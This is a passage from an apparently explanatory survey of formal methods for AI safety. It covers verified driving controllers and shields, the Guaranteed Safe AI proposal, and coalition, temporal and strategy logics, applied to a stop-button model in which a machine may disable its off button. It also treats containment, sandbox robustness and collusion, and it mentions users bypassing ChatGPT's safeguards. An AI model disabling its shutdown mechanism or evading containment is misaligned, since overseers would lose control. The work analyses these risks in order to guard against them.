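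Both networks performed flawlessly in their own simulations but failed verification. NCubeV returned thousands of input regions where the network violates the condition. The researchers then started the simulator from one representative point in each region and counted crashes, once with ordinary traffic and once with a front car that makes an emergency stop.

| | First network | Second network |
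|---|---|---|
| Cars in the specification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time to list the regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with a violation | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes, front car stops hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Braking would have avoided all 538 of the first network's crashes in ordinary traffic. Prebet and colleagues blame the training environment, where front cars rarely brake hard, the ego car always has full braking power, and runs seem to start from only a small part of the possible situations. For the second network, they made cars start an emergency stop with 15% probability in each control round and had 80% of the starting states satisfy the invariant. That network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, but the verifier still found the 11,059 regions. The second network's larger crash counts do not show that it drives worse,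 because its specification covered more cars and the starting points came from the verifier's list of failures.

Without protection, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs that started from states satisfying the invariant, with a front car that braked hard and an ego car limited to its minimum braking. With either the monitor or the shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47.

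The zero is an experimental result, though, because the simulator violates the model's assumptions. It occasionally produces speeds below 0 or above V, so the researchers had to widen the shield's limits. Such a shield normally also checks that the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and switches off when they do not. Here that check would have switched the shield off in most situations, so the researchers reduced it to a test of whether the current state satisfies the invariant. The simulator also computes motion in small time steps. In 181 of the second network's test cases in ordinary traffic, and 40 with a braking front car, the ego car crashed even when it braked, which the theorem rules out. These crashes disappeared with finer steps, but almost all of those caused by the network itself remained.

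Prebet and colleagues call this mismatch a model-to-simulation gap. In their study they treated the written specification as correct and the simulator as mistaken, but they concede that the specification can be wrong instead. Without a specification, it is harder to say whether the model or the simulator should change.

### Shields that adapt and controllers that can be repaired

A shield has to allow for the worst case of anything its designer did not know. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that becomes less restrictive as measurements come in. In one example, a train has to stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The proof in dL uses only bounds on θ and φ, so the shield can use tighter bounds later without a new proof.

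Suppose the strongest braking command is 2 metres per second squared. If the shield has only the bounds θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.2, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 = 1, and a train at 20 metres per second needs 200 metres to stop. Once measurements narrow the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 1.75 and the stopping distance falls to about 114 metres. Feng and colleagues require that better bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the overall guarantee is probabilistic. Feng and colleagues also consider a track whose slope is an unknown function of position. A measurement in one place limits how steep the track can be nearby, and the limit loosens as the train moves away.

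Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, change the controller itself, whereas a shield leaves the faulty network as it is. Their method, ReachECO, does not use dL. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one action in each. A program computes, step by step, boxes that contain every state the system could reach. If a box leads to danger, the program looks for a safer action there. If none exists, for example because a car is already going too fast, it looks for one a step earlier. Finally, it looks for a single assignment of actions to cells that satisfies all the repairs together, and changes only the cells it has to.

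Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller the method certifies is safe under the modelled dynamics, although the method may also return "unknown". It repaired all five cruise controllers they trained, making them safe for unlimited time, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. After extra training with a rival method that was given the same information, none of the controllers was fully safe in tests. In a car-navigation task, the original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 trials but failed verification, and changing 39 cells was enough to certify it. Sampled runs almost never visited some of those cells, which may be rare dangers that testing missed or harmless states that the oversized boxes made look dangerous. All the test systems had few dimensions, and Kresse and colleagues name scaling up as the main challenge.

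### When the environment is an opponent

ReachECO's search must find an action such that, for every box the system could then be in, there is a further safe action, and so on. This is a game against the environment. dL cannot express it because its programs, like those of PDL, do not indicate who makes each choice.

*Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) introduces a logic with two players, called Angel and Demon. The formula ⟨α⟩φ now means that Angel has a strategy that makes φ true at the end of the game α whatever Demon does, and [α]φ means that Demon has a strategy that makes φ true whatever Angel does. Angel decides which side of a ∪ to play, how many times to repeat a loop, and how long a differential equation runs. A new operator, αᵈ, swaps the players' roles within α. Platzer uses it to define α ∩ β, in which Demon chooses between α and β. In a program without the new operator,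 Angel makes every choice, so ⟨α⟩φ means, as before, that φ holds after some run of α, and [α]φ means that φ holds after every run.

The logic extends a game logic for discrete systems that Rohit Parikh introduced in 1983, and in that simpler setting the stop-button model gives an example. Let the human be Angel and the machine Demon:

⟨((work+wait) ∪ (work+press)) ∩ ((cut+wait) ∪ (cut+press))⟩off

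The machine picks working or cutting, and the human then picks waiting or pressing. The formula is true in mode live, because the human can press in either case. It stays true if the human has to move first:

⟨((work+wait) ∩ (cut+wait)) ∪ ((work+press) ∩ (cut+press))⟩off

Platzer's example has two robots, WALL-E and EVE, on a one-dimensional planet. They start at most 1 apart and at the same velocity, and EVE, who plays Angel, wants to stay within that distance. In each round WALL-E accelerates or brakes, EVE sees this and then accelerates or brakes, and WALL-E decides how long they move, up to one time unit. WALL-E also decides when the game ends. EVE wins by copying WALL-E's choice in every round, which keeps their velocities equal and the distance between them constant. Treating WALL-E as an opponent is the cautious assumption when EVE does not know what WALL-E will do or whether WALL-E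 is hostile.

In every such game, from every state, exactly one side has a winning strategy. In symbols, this is ¬⟨α⟩¬φ ↔ [α]φ, which means that Demon can force φ to be true exactly when Angel cannot force it to be false. Platzer proves this by working up from the parts of a game to the whole. Suppose the result holds for α and β, and Angel cannot force ¬φ in α ∪ β. Then Angel cannot force ¬φ in either α or β, so Demon can force φ in each and wins whichever one Angel picks.

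For repetition, let Z be the set of states from which Angel cannot force ¬φ by repeating α. Every state in Z satisfies φ, because otherwise Angel could stop at once and win. Angel also cannot force the game out of Z in one round, since that would lead to a state from which Angel wins. By the assumption about α, Demon can therefore keep the game inside Z in every round. Angel must eventually stop, and φ is true when that happens.

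This last step depends on a rule that no player may repeat forever. In the game (x := 0 ∩ x := 1)*, Angel wants x to be 0 at the end and Demon keeps setting it to 1. Without the rule, Angel could refuse to stop, and neither player would win. With the rule, Demon wins unless x was 0 at the start and Angel stops immediately. The theorem also requires the players to move one at a time and to see each other's moves. Coalition logic covers games with simultaneous choices, where sometimes neither player can force a win.

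### The same pattern for AI in general

A dL proof needs a description of the physical system, a formula that defines "safe", and a theorem prover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building powerful AI systems around the same three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation increases.

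Their reason is that testing cannot show that failures are absent. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Cause-and-effect models that experts have audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics rank higher still. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly. They suggest nondeterminism instead, so that the model allows a range of human behaviour and the verifier checks all of it. The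 highway model treats the other driver this way.

Specifications get harder to write as the system gets more general. A car must not collide, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. A measurable substitute for harm may work well until a capable system optimizes against it, because the system can then score well on the substitute while still causing harm.

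Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This showed that the software would run as designed, but not that the transistors would work or that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Despite enormous investment, self-driving cars come with no proof that they will not crash. Proving safety from the threats that worry people most would be even harder. In Dickson's view, predicting whether a new DNA sequence could hurt someone would require simulating an entire human body, and in 2022 the leading effort simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates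 that the missing biology would take "like a thousand years of progress".

Nora Ammann answers these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be correct without being exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 40, and a proof that covers the whole range covers the actual value. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more. A runtime monitor can then compare the world with the model and switch to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. Ammann adds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this approach they are at least written down.

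A dL theorem has the form "if the world behaves like this, the car is safe", and a monitor checks whether the world does behave like this. Monitoring therefore seems useful even with a guarantee, although a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* said it would be pointless if there really were one. The same commenter called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". The highway study shows that a theorem's assumptions can be hard to meet, since even two cars in one lane of a simulator broke them often enough to disable the shield.

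The point about overapproximation is harder to answer, and how much it matters depends on what is being modeled. If the car ahead is allowed to brake as hard as it can, the ego car has to leave more space. A model that allows people to react to a chatbot's answer in any way includes harmful reactions to every answer, so a verifier using it would reject everything the chatbot could output. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But people might not be able to audit those models, and the proposal depends on models that people can trust.

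A guarantee weakens as the period it covers gets longer. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps supports a probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. The reply to the critics therefore suggests verifying short periods, and shutting the system down or switching it to a safe mode if a new verification hasn't succeeded by the end of each period.

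The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* in November 2025. As programme director, Ammann set out the programme's second thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, explaining the change on the grounds that AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

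ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning branch and moved its £18 million into tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. The first application is cybersecurity, where most of what needs verifying is software and models match the world more closely. Although sceptical about biology, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. An earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that verified components could withstand sustained attack by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

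Work on physical systems is still planned for later. One design in the thesis combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a single guarantee covering all three, much like the monitored network on the highway. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, more will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people check them.

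## What agents can ensure: coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic

Differential game logic has two players who take turns. Coalition logic, which Marc Pauly published in 2002, allows any number of agents, who all choose at the same moment, as the machine and the human do in the stop-button model. A coalition C is any set of agents acting together, including the empty set ∅ and the set N of all agents. The formula ⟪C⟫Xφ means that C can make φ true at the next step whatever the other agents do.

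The formula ⟪C⟫Xφ is true in a state if the members of C have a joint choice that makes φ true in the resulting state, whatever the agents outside C choose. The members of C do not see what the others choose, so the same joint choice has to work for everything the others might do.

In mode live, the transition table of the stop-button model comes down to four outcomes:

| | h waits | h presses |
|---|---|---|
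| m works | live | off |
| m cuts | dead | off |

The human picks a column and the machine picks a row. The human can ensure φ if φ is true throughout some column, and the machine can ensure φ if φ is true throughout some row.

- ⟪h⟫X off is true, because pressing leads to off in both rows.
- ⟪m⟫X ¬off is false, because both rows contain "off".
- ⟪h⟫X live is false, because waiting may lead to dead and pressing leads to off.

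So the human can stop the machine but cannot keep it both running and stoppable. The machine cannot ensure live either, since the human may press. Together they can ensure it if the machine works and the human waits, so ⟪{m,h}⟫X live is true.

For the coalition of all agents and the empty coalition, the new operator coincides with operators of PDL. The formula ⟪N⟫Xφ is equivalent to ⟨any⟩φ, which is true if at least one of the four outcomes satisfies φ, and ⟪∅⟫Xφ is equivalent to [any]φ, which is true if all four do. PDL has no operators for the other coalitions. It expresses the human's power to stop the machine as [press]off, which specifies the action, whereas ⟪h⟫X off is true if any of the human's choices guarantees that the machine will be off.

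### Pauly's axioms

Ågotnes and Alechina (2011), in *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge*, list Pauly's axioms. In the notation used here, with ⊤ for a statement that is always true and ⊥ for a contradiction, they are:

- ¬⟪C⟫X⊥. No coalition can bring about a contradiction.
- ⟪C⟫X⊤. Every coalition can ensure what is true anyway.
- ¬⟪∅⟫X¬φ → ⟪N⟫Xφ. If φ is not bound to be false at the next step, some combination of choices makes it true, and all the agents together can pick that combination.
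- ⟪C⟫X(φ ∧ ψ) → ⟪C⟫Xψ. Whoever can ensure two things at once can ensure either of them.
- ⟪C⟫Xφ ∧ ⟪D⟫Xψ → ⟪C∪D⟫X(φ ∧ ψ), provided that C and D have no member in common. Separate coalitions can combine what each can ensure.

The proof system also contains propositional logic and a rule for replacing a formula inside the operator with a provably equivalent one. Every valid formula of coalition logic can be proved in this system.

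The last axiom, called superadditivity, lets us show without the table of outcomes that the machine cannot ensure ¬off if the human can ensure off. If it could, the two together could ensure off ∧ ¬off, which the first axiom excludes. Superadditivity also implies that a coalition keeps its powers when it gains members. Suppose C can ensure φ. Any new members can ensure ⊤, so the enlarged coalition can ensure φ ∧ ⊤, which is equivalent to φ.

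The proviso about common members is necessary because the human can ensure off by pressing and ¬off by waiting, but cannot ensure both at once.

The same fact explains why ability does not obey the law for operators of the "every" kind. For ability, that law would be

⟪C⟫X(φ → ψ) ∧ ⟪C⟫Xφ → ⟪C⟫Xψ

For a counterexample, take the human in mode live, with "off" for φ and "live" for ψ. The human can ensure off → live by waiting, because the machine is then not off and the implication is vacuously true. The human can also ensure off by pressing. But the human cannot ensure live, as we have seen. The two premises hold because of different choices, waiting and pressing, which the human cannot make at the same time.

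An effectivity function describes all of this without mentioning choices. It gives, for each coalition, the sets of states to which the coalition can confine the next state. In mode live, the human can confine it to {off} or to {live, dead}, and the machine to {live, off} or to {dead, off}. Each can also ensure any set that contains either of its two sets. (Cartesian frames, a later theory of agents and environments, use the same idea of ensurable outcomes.) With finitely many states, an effectivity function comes from some game exactly when it satisfies five conditions that match the axioms. With infinitely many states, Ågotnes and Alechina require a sixth, that some set certain to contain the next state has no smaller such set inside it. In every game, the set of all states that can come next has this property.

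### Strategies over time

Coalition logic describes what a coalition can ensure in one step. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) combined coalitions with the temporal operators. In the resulting logic, ATL, the formula ⟪C⟫Fφ means that C can ensure that φ is true now or later, and ⟪C⟫Gφ means that C can keep φ true forever. ATL also has an operator U for "until", where φ U ψ means that ψ is true now or later and φ is true until then. Fφ is short for ⊤ U φ.

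A strategy specifies what an agent chooses after each finite sequence of states. The formula ⟪C⟫Gφ is true if the members of C can fix their strategies so that φ is true throughout every history that remains possible when the other agents choose freely. The empty coalition has no strategies to fix, so ⟪∅⟫ means "on every history", while ⟪N⟫ means "on some history". These are the two path quantifiers of CTL, so ATL contains CTL.

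*Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of what the other coalitions add. Suppose two processes, α and β, must keep a larger system from ever failing. The ATL formula ⟪{α,β}⟫G ¬fail means that they can do so whatever the other processes do. CTL and even CTL* can express only whether all the processes together could prevent failure, which is of little use if the others are unreliable.

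*The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers have applied ATL and its relatives to autonomous submarines, vehicles and manufacturing robots, as well as to voting protocols and smart contracts. It divides the typical requirements into functionality, which means that honest agents can always get the promised result, and security, which means that malicious agents cannot complete some harmful task.

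#### The fixed-point algorithm

To check an ATL formula, a computer repeats one operation. Given a set S of states, it finds every state from which the coalition can force the next state to be in S. Control theorists call these states the controllable predecessors of S.

To evaluate ⟪h⟫F off, the computer starts with the states where off is already true and works backwards. The task never affects the moves, so the computer only needs to track the three modes.

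1. Start with {off}.
2. From live, pressing leads to off whatever the machine does, so add live. From dead, nothing leads to off. The set is now {live, off}.
3. Look for predecessors of {live, off}. A dead button stays dead, so there is nothing to add, and the computation stops.

The formula ⟪h⟫F off is therefore true in live and off, and false in dead.

For ⟪h⟫G live, the computer starts with the states that satisfy "live" and removes those that the human cannot keep in the set.

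1. Start with {live}.
2. If the human waits, the machine may cut, which leads to dead. If the human presses, the next mode is off. Neither choice is certain to stay in {live}, so remove live.
3. The set is empty, and the computation stops.

The formula is false in every state. For the coalition of both agents, the second step would keep live, because working and waiting leads back to live, so ⟪{m,h}⟫G live is true in live.

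The algorithm is correct because of two equivalences:

- ⟪C⟫Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟪C⟫X⟪C⟫Fφ
- ⟪C⟫Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟪C⟫X⟪C⟫Gφ

Each equivalence gives an equation for the set of states we want, and a solution is called a fixed point. An equation may have several solutions. For ⟪h⟫F off, the set of all states is also a solution, even though the machine never stops if it starts in dead. We want the smallest solution for F and the largest for G. The smallest solution for F includes a state only if the goal is a finite number of steps away. We find the smallest solution by growing the set from the goal states, and the largest by shrinking the set. Both processes end if the model is finite.

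One of the questions at the start was whether the human can keep the power to stop the machine. The algorithm gives a more interesting answer than a plain no:

- ⟪h⟫G ¬off is true in live. The human can keep the machine running forever, by always waiting.
- ⟪h⟫G ⟪h⟫X off is also true in live. The human can make sure of always being able to have the machine off at the next step, by pressing now, after which it stays off.
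- ⟪h⟫G(¬off ∧ ⟪h⟫X off) is false. The part in brackets is true only in live, so this formula is equivalent to ⟪h⟫G live.

The formula in the middle is true even though the only sure way to satisfy it is to turn the machine off. A designer who wrote only that formula might mistakenly think that it guaranteed lasting oversight of a working machine.

#### What ATL leaves out

*On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) proved that the original version of ATL cannot express an open-ended "until", in which one condition holds either forever or until another does. For example, by always working, the machine can ensure that the mode stays live either forever or until it is off. It cannot ensure either outcome alone, because the human chooses whether to press. CTL can express this open-ended "until" by combining "always" and "until", but ATL needs a further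 operator, called Release.

ATL also requires a coalition operator directly before each temporal operator. The richer logic ATL* drops this restriction, and some of its formulas require strategies with memory. In ATL, whenever a coalition can ensure a goal, it can do so with a memoryless strategy, which depends only on the current state. The ATL* formula ⟪{m,h}⟫(X live ∧ F off) means that the two agents can keep the machine live for one more step and still turn it off eventually. In mode live, they can do this by working and waiting once and then pressing. A memoryless strategy would prescribe the same actions every time the machine is in live, so it would either never stop the machine or stop it too early.

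### What agents cannot ensure

A security requirement concerns what an agent is unable to do. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, adds an operator to coalition logic for "C is unable to ensure φ", defined as ¬⟪C⟫Xφ. Because the operator only abbreviates this formula, it adds no expressive power. Wang introduces it because inability has its own laws, which are easy to get wrong.

If a coalition cannot ensure φ, none of its subsets can either, though a larger coalition containing it might. In Wang's example, two agents each choose between a and b, and p comes true only if both choose a. Neither agent can ensure p alone, because the other may choose b, but together they can.

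An agent can sometimes ensure that one of two things happens without being able to ensure either one in particular, which Wang calls coarse-grained control. For example, the machine in mode live cannot ensure live or ensure off, but it can ensure "live or off" by working.

In Platzer's games, where the players take turns, if one side cannot ensure φ, the other side can ensure ¬φ. This can fail when the players move simultaneously. In matching pennies, each of two players shows heads or tails, and p is true if the coins match. The first player cannot ensure p, because the second might show the opposite side, and the second cannot ensure ¬p, because the first might show the same side. Either player would need to see the other's choice before moving to be sure of the result they want, and simultaneous moves prevent this.

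The stop-button model has no such case, because a press overrides whatever the machine does. It would have one if there were two buttons and, at each step, the machine disconnected one while the human pressed one. The machine would keep running if the human pressed the disconnected button and turn off otherwise, so the human could not ensure off and the machine could not ensure ¬off.

A coalition's inability to ensure φ guarantees that the remaining agents can ensure ¬φ only when the coalition contains all the agents or none of them. If all the agents together cannot ensure φ, then no combination of choices leads to φ, so ¬⟪N⟫Xφ is equivalent to ⟪∅⟫X¬φ.

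#### Is inability enough for containment?

Wang argues that a containment mechanism is trustworthy because the contained system cannot get around it. The stop-button machine seems well contained by that criterion. In mode live, ¬⟪m⟫X dead is true, since cutting leads to off if the human presses. But if the human waits, cutting produces a dead button. A designer might want to make three claims about mode live.

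| Claim | Formula | In live |
|---|---|---|
| The machine cannot ensure a dead button | ¬⟪m⟫X dead | true |
| The human can prevent a dead button | ⟪h⟫X ¬dead | true |
| No combination of choices leads to a dead button | ⟪∅⟫X ¬dead | false |

The claims get stronger as we go down the table. If no combination leads to dead, the human can trivially prevent it, and if the human can prevent it, by superadditivity the machine cannot ensure it. Wang acknowledges that inability is not a complete safety guarantee, because harm may still occur under some joint choices. Arguably, the inability claim alone gives very little safety, since it would be true even of a machine that cut the button at every opportunity, as long as the human could in theory press it at the same moment.

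A safety claim should therefore be one of the stronger two. Making ⟪∅⟫X ¬dead true would require a machine without the option to cut. The claim that the human can prevent a dead button is already true, but it is useful only if the human does so. In mode live, the only way is to press the button, which ends the task.

The claim that the overseer can *always* prevent a dead button needs some care. The obvious formula, ⟪∅⟫G ⟪h⟫X ¬dead, is false in live, because one moment of inattention can lead to a dead button that nobody can revive. What is true is

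⟪∅⟫G(¬dead → ⟪h⟫X ¬dead)

This means that on every history, whenever the button is not dead, the human can keep it from dying at the next step. All these formulas assume that the agents can see which state they are in. The logic of knowledge removes this assumption.

#### Full inability and collusion

In a follow-up, Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, points out that an agent who cannot ensure φ may still be able to ensure ¬φ. Wang distinguishes four kinds of power that a coalition can have over a statement:

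- full control: it can ensure φ and can ensure ¬φ;
- positive determination: it can ensure φ but not ¬φ;
- adverse determination: it can ensure ¬φ but not φ;
- full inability: it can ensure neither.

When several monitors can each trigger an emergency shutdown, each has positive determination over the shutdown, meaning that it can ensure the shutdown but cannot prevent it. In mode live, the human has full control over whether the machine is off at the next step, and the machine has full inability. The second fact follows from the first, because Wang proves that whenever one coalition has full control over a statement, the remaining agents have full inability. The human and the machine both have adverse determination over "dead", because each can prevent a dead button but neither can ensure one.

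Wang suggests that a robust sandbox may require full inability over critical safety variables, meaning that the system can neither force a breach nor guarantee that none occurs. A system that cannot force a breach but can guarantee that none occurs might use this power as leverage. The worry makes sense for a system that could threaten to withdraw its protection. As a general requirement, though, full inability would rule out the stop-button machine, which can guarantee, by working, that the button does not go dead. To take this power away, we would have to change the model so that the button might fail even while the machine works, which would make nobody safer. Full inability also doesn't prevent breaches. If a breach occurred whenever the coins matched in matching pennies, both players would have full inability, but breaches could still occur.

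The definition does lead to a measure of resistance to collusion. Wang calls a system k-robust with respect to φ if every coalition of at most k agents has full inability over φ. Suppose five overseers decide by majority vote whether to release a system. Any two of them can neither force nor block a release, but any three can do both, so the arrangement is 2-robust. If release required unanimous consent, a single overseer could block it, and the arrangement would not be even 1-robust. Unanimity protects at least as well against a bad release, but it scores lower because the measure treats the power to prevent harm and the power to cause it alike. For safety, it would make more sense to count only the coalitions that can ensure the harmful outcome.

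### Strategy logic

In ATL, each coalition operator introduces new strategies, and a formula cannot refer back to a strategy that an earlier operator introduced. Strategy logic gives strategies names. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced a version in 2007 for two players who take turns, and Mogavero and colleagues extended it to any number of agents who choose simultaneously. In their logic, ∃x means "there is a strategy x", ∀x means "for every strategy x", and (h,x) means that agent h follows strategy x. (They use double brackets instead of ∃ and ∀.) The ATL formula ⟪h⟫F off becomes

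∃x ∀y (h,x)(m,y) F off

With names, a formula can require two agents to follow the same strategy, as two robots with identical software would, or let one agent switch strategies halfway while the others carry on. It can also require a single strategy to serve two purposes. In mode live, the ATL formula ⟪{m,h}⟫G live ∧ ⟪h⟫G ¬dead is true. The human can let a cooperative machine run forever, and the human can rule out a dead button. But can the human do both with the same strategy? In strategy logic, the question is whether this formula is true:

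∃x (∃y (h,x)(m,y) G live ∧ ∀y (h,x)(m,y) G ¬dead)

It is false. If some machine strategy keeps the mode live forever against x, then x must prescribe waiting for as long as the mode is live, so a machine that cuts at the first step will succeed. In this model, an overseer who is willing to leave a well-behaved machine alone cannot also guarantee that the button keeps working. The ATL formula does not reveal this conflict, since each of its two conjuncts is true.

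### Changing the model

All of these logics evaluate formulas in a fixed model, but real systems change when people upgrade software or repair machines. Galimullin and colleagues propose strategy logics with operators that change the model during evaluation. The formula [update]φ means that φ is true in the updated model. The idea comes from dynamic epistemic logic, where an announcement changes the model by removing the states incompatible with it.

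One example is an atomic swap, a contract in which Anna and Brita exchange two assets without having to trust each other. Suppose Anna can ensure that whenever both have deposited their assets, the swap eventually goes through. The designers then consider an upgrade that lets either party reject the swap. Anna would lose this power after the upgrade, because Brita could reject. If φ states that Anna has the power, then [add_reject]¬φ is true.

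Let "repair" be an update to the stop-button model that gives the human an extra choice in mode dead, leading to live. In mode dead, ⟪h⟫F off is false, but [repair]⟪h⟫F off is true. In the updated model, the fixed-point algorithm adds live to {off} as before and then adds dead, because the human can repair the button first. The formula ⟪h⟫G live is still false everywhere in the updated model, because the machine can still cut while the human waits.

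Galimullin and colleagues list three challenges: defining useful updates, finding an update that makes a given formula true, and building software for both. They also want formulas that quantify over all possible updates, to verify that no update leads to an unsafe state. However, even simple logics of announcements become undecidable when formulas can quantify over announcements.

Some logics let players change the model during play. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) describes a "demon" who removes transitions and an "angel" who adds them, each with a limited budget per step, while a "traveller" moves through the resulting model. In one example, the demon is a security engineer and the traveller is a user. From every state outside the administration module, an engineer with a budget of 2 can keep the user out forever by removing transitions that lead to the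 module. In another example, a user who has typed a wrong password is stuck in an error state. An angel with a budget of 1 can add a transition back to the login page but cannot make the user take it.

### The cost of model checking

The fixed-point algorithm for ATL takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. The other logics require more computation. The table gives the computational complexity when all agents know the current state.

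| Logic | Complexity of model checking |
|---|---|
| Coalition logic and ATL | polynomial time |
| ATL*, memoryless strategies | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL*, strategies with memory | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic with one goal at a time | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy logic | non-elementary |

A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A 2EXPTIME-complete problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, of the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 quintillion for n = 6. A problem is non-elementary if no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to solve it. Mogavero and colleagues show that the height of the tower can grow with the number of alternations between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy".

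Most of this computation time is due to the formula. For a fixed formula of strategy logic, the time is polynomial in the size of the model, and the formulas that engineers want to check are often short. Mogavero and colleagues also showed why formulas with one goal at a time are easier to check. In full strategy logic, a strategy chosen in response to another may depend on all of the other strategy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. With one goal at a time, the response only needs to depend on what the other agents have done so far and are doing now, so the algorithm can work with actions instead of entire strategies.

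ATL's polynomial-time bound can be misleading because it applies to models that list every transition. Twenty agents with two choices each have 1,048,576 joint choices in a single state. Engineers usually describe the transitions with short formulas, such as "if agent 3 chooses *open*, go to state 7". Laroussinie and colleagues proved that checking ATL on such descriptions is Δ₃ᵖ-complete. Δ₃ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions like "is there a joint choice that works against every reply?" This is harder than NP unless a large family of complexity classes collapses. An earlier analysis found a lower complexity because its algorithm handled negation incorrectly. The algorithm failed because these games are not determined. As in matching pennies, one side may be unable to enforce φ while the other is unable to enforce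 ¬φ.

Fairness constraints increase the computation needed for model checking. They exclude unrealistic histories, such as those in which a process that is always ready to run never gets a turn. Alur and colleagues showed that ATL model checking stays polynomial under weak fairness constraints, which concern processes that are continuously ready. Under strong fairness constraints, which also cover processes that are repeatedly ready but with interruptions, their method needs polynomial memory but may take much more than polynomial time. For the logics of Catta and colleagues, model checking is PSPACE-complete if only the demon or only the angel can act. For the full logic with both, they give an upper bound of exponential memory.

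Despite the worst-case complexity of model checking ATL*, people still build tools for it. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) presented a model checker that represents sets of states symbolically instead of listing each state. It outperformed earlier tools on artificial benchmarks and a cybersecurity scenario.

The satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete for coalition logic, with or without Wang's operator for full inability, but undecidable for strategy logic. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2016) proved in *Reasoning about Strategies* that it is decidable in doubly exponential time for strategy logic formulas with one goal at a time, which is no harder than for ATL*.

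## What agents know, and how it limits what they can do

Coalition logic and ATL, as described so far, allow an agent to choose a different action in every state. An agent can do this only if it can tell the states apart. In the stop-button model, the machine can tell them apart, but the human cannot because the human does not see the task. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, makes such limits part of the model. Georg Henrik von Wright began its modern study in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it a possible-worlds semantics in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

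### What an agent can rule out

For each agent i, the model now has a relation ~_i between states, where s ~_i t means that i cannot tell s from t. The formula K_iφ, "i knows φ", is true in s if φ is true in every state t such that s ~_i t. The human's relation sorts the six states into three pairs, one for each mode, while the machine's relation links each state only to itself. In the live state with a harmful task:

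- K_h live is true, because the mode is live in both states that h considers possible.
- K_h harmful is false, because the task is harmless in one of them.
- K_m harmful is true.
- K_h(K_m harmful ∨ K_m ¬harmful) is true. The human knows that the machine knows which task it has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) sets out the principles that this definition commits us to:

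- K_i(φ → ψ) → (K_iφ → K_iψ). Agents draw the conclusions that follow from what they know.
- K_iφ → φ. What an agent knows is true.
- K_iφ → K_iK_iφ. Agents know what they know (positive introspection).
- ¬K_iφ → K_i¬K_iφ. Agents know what they do not know (negative introspection).

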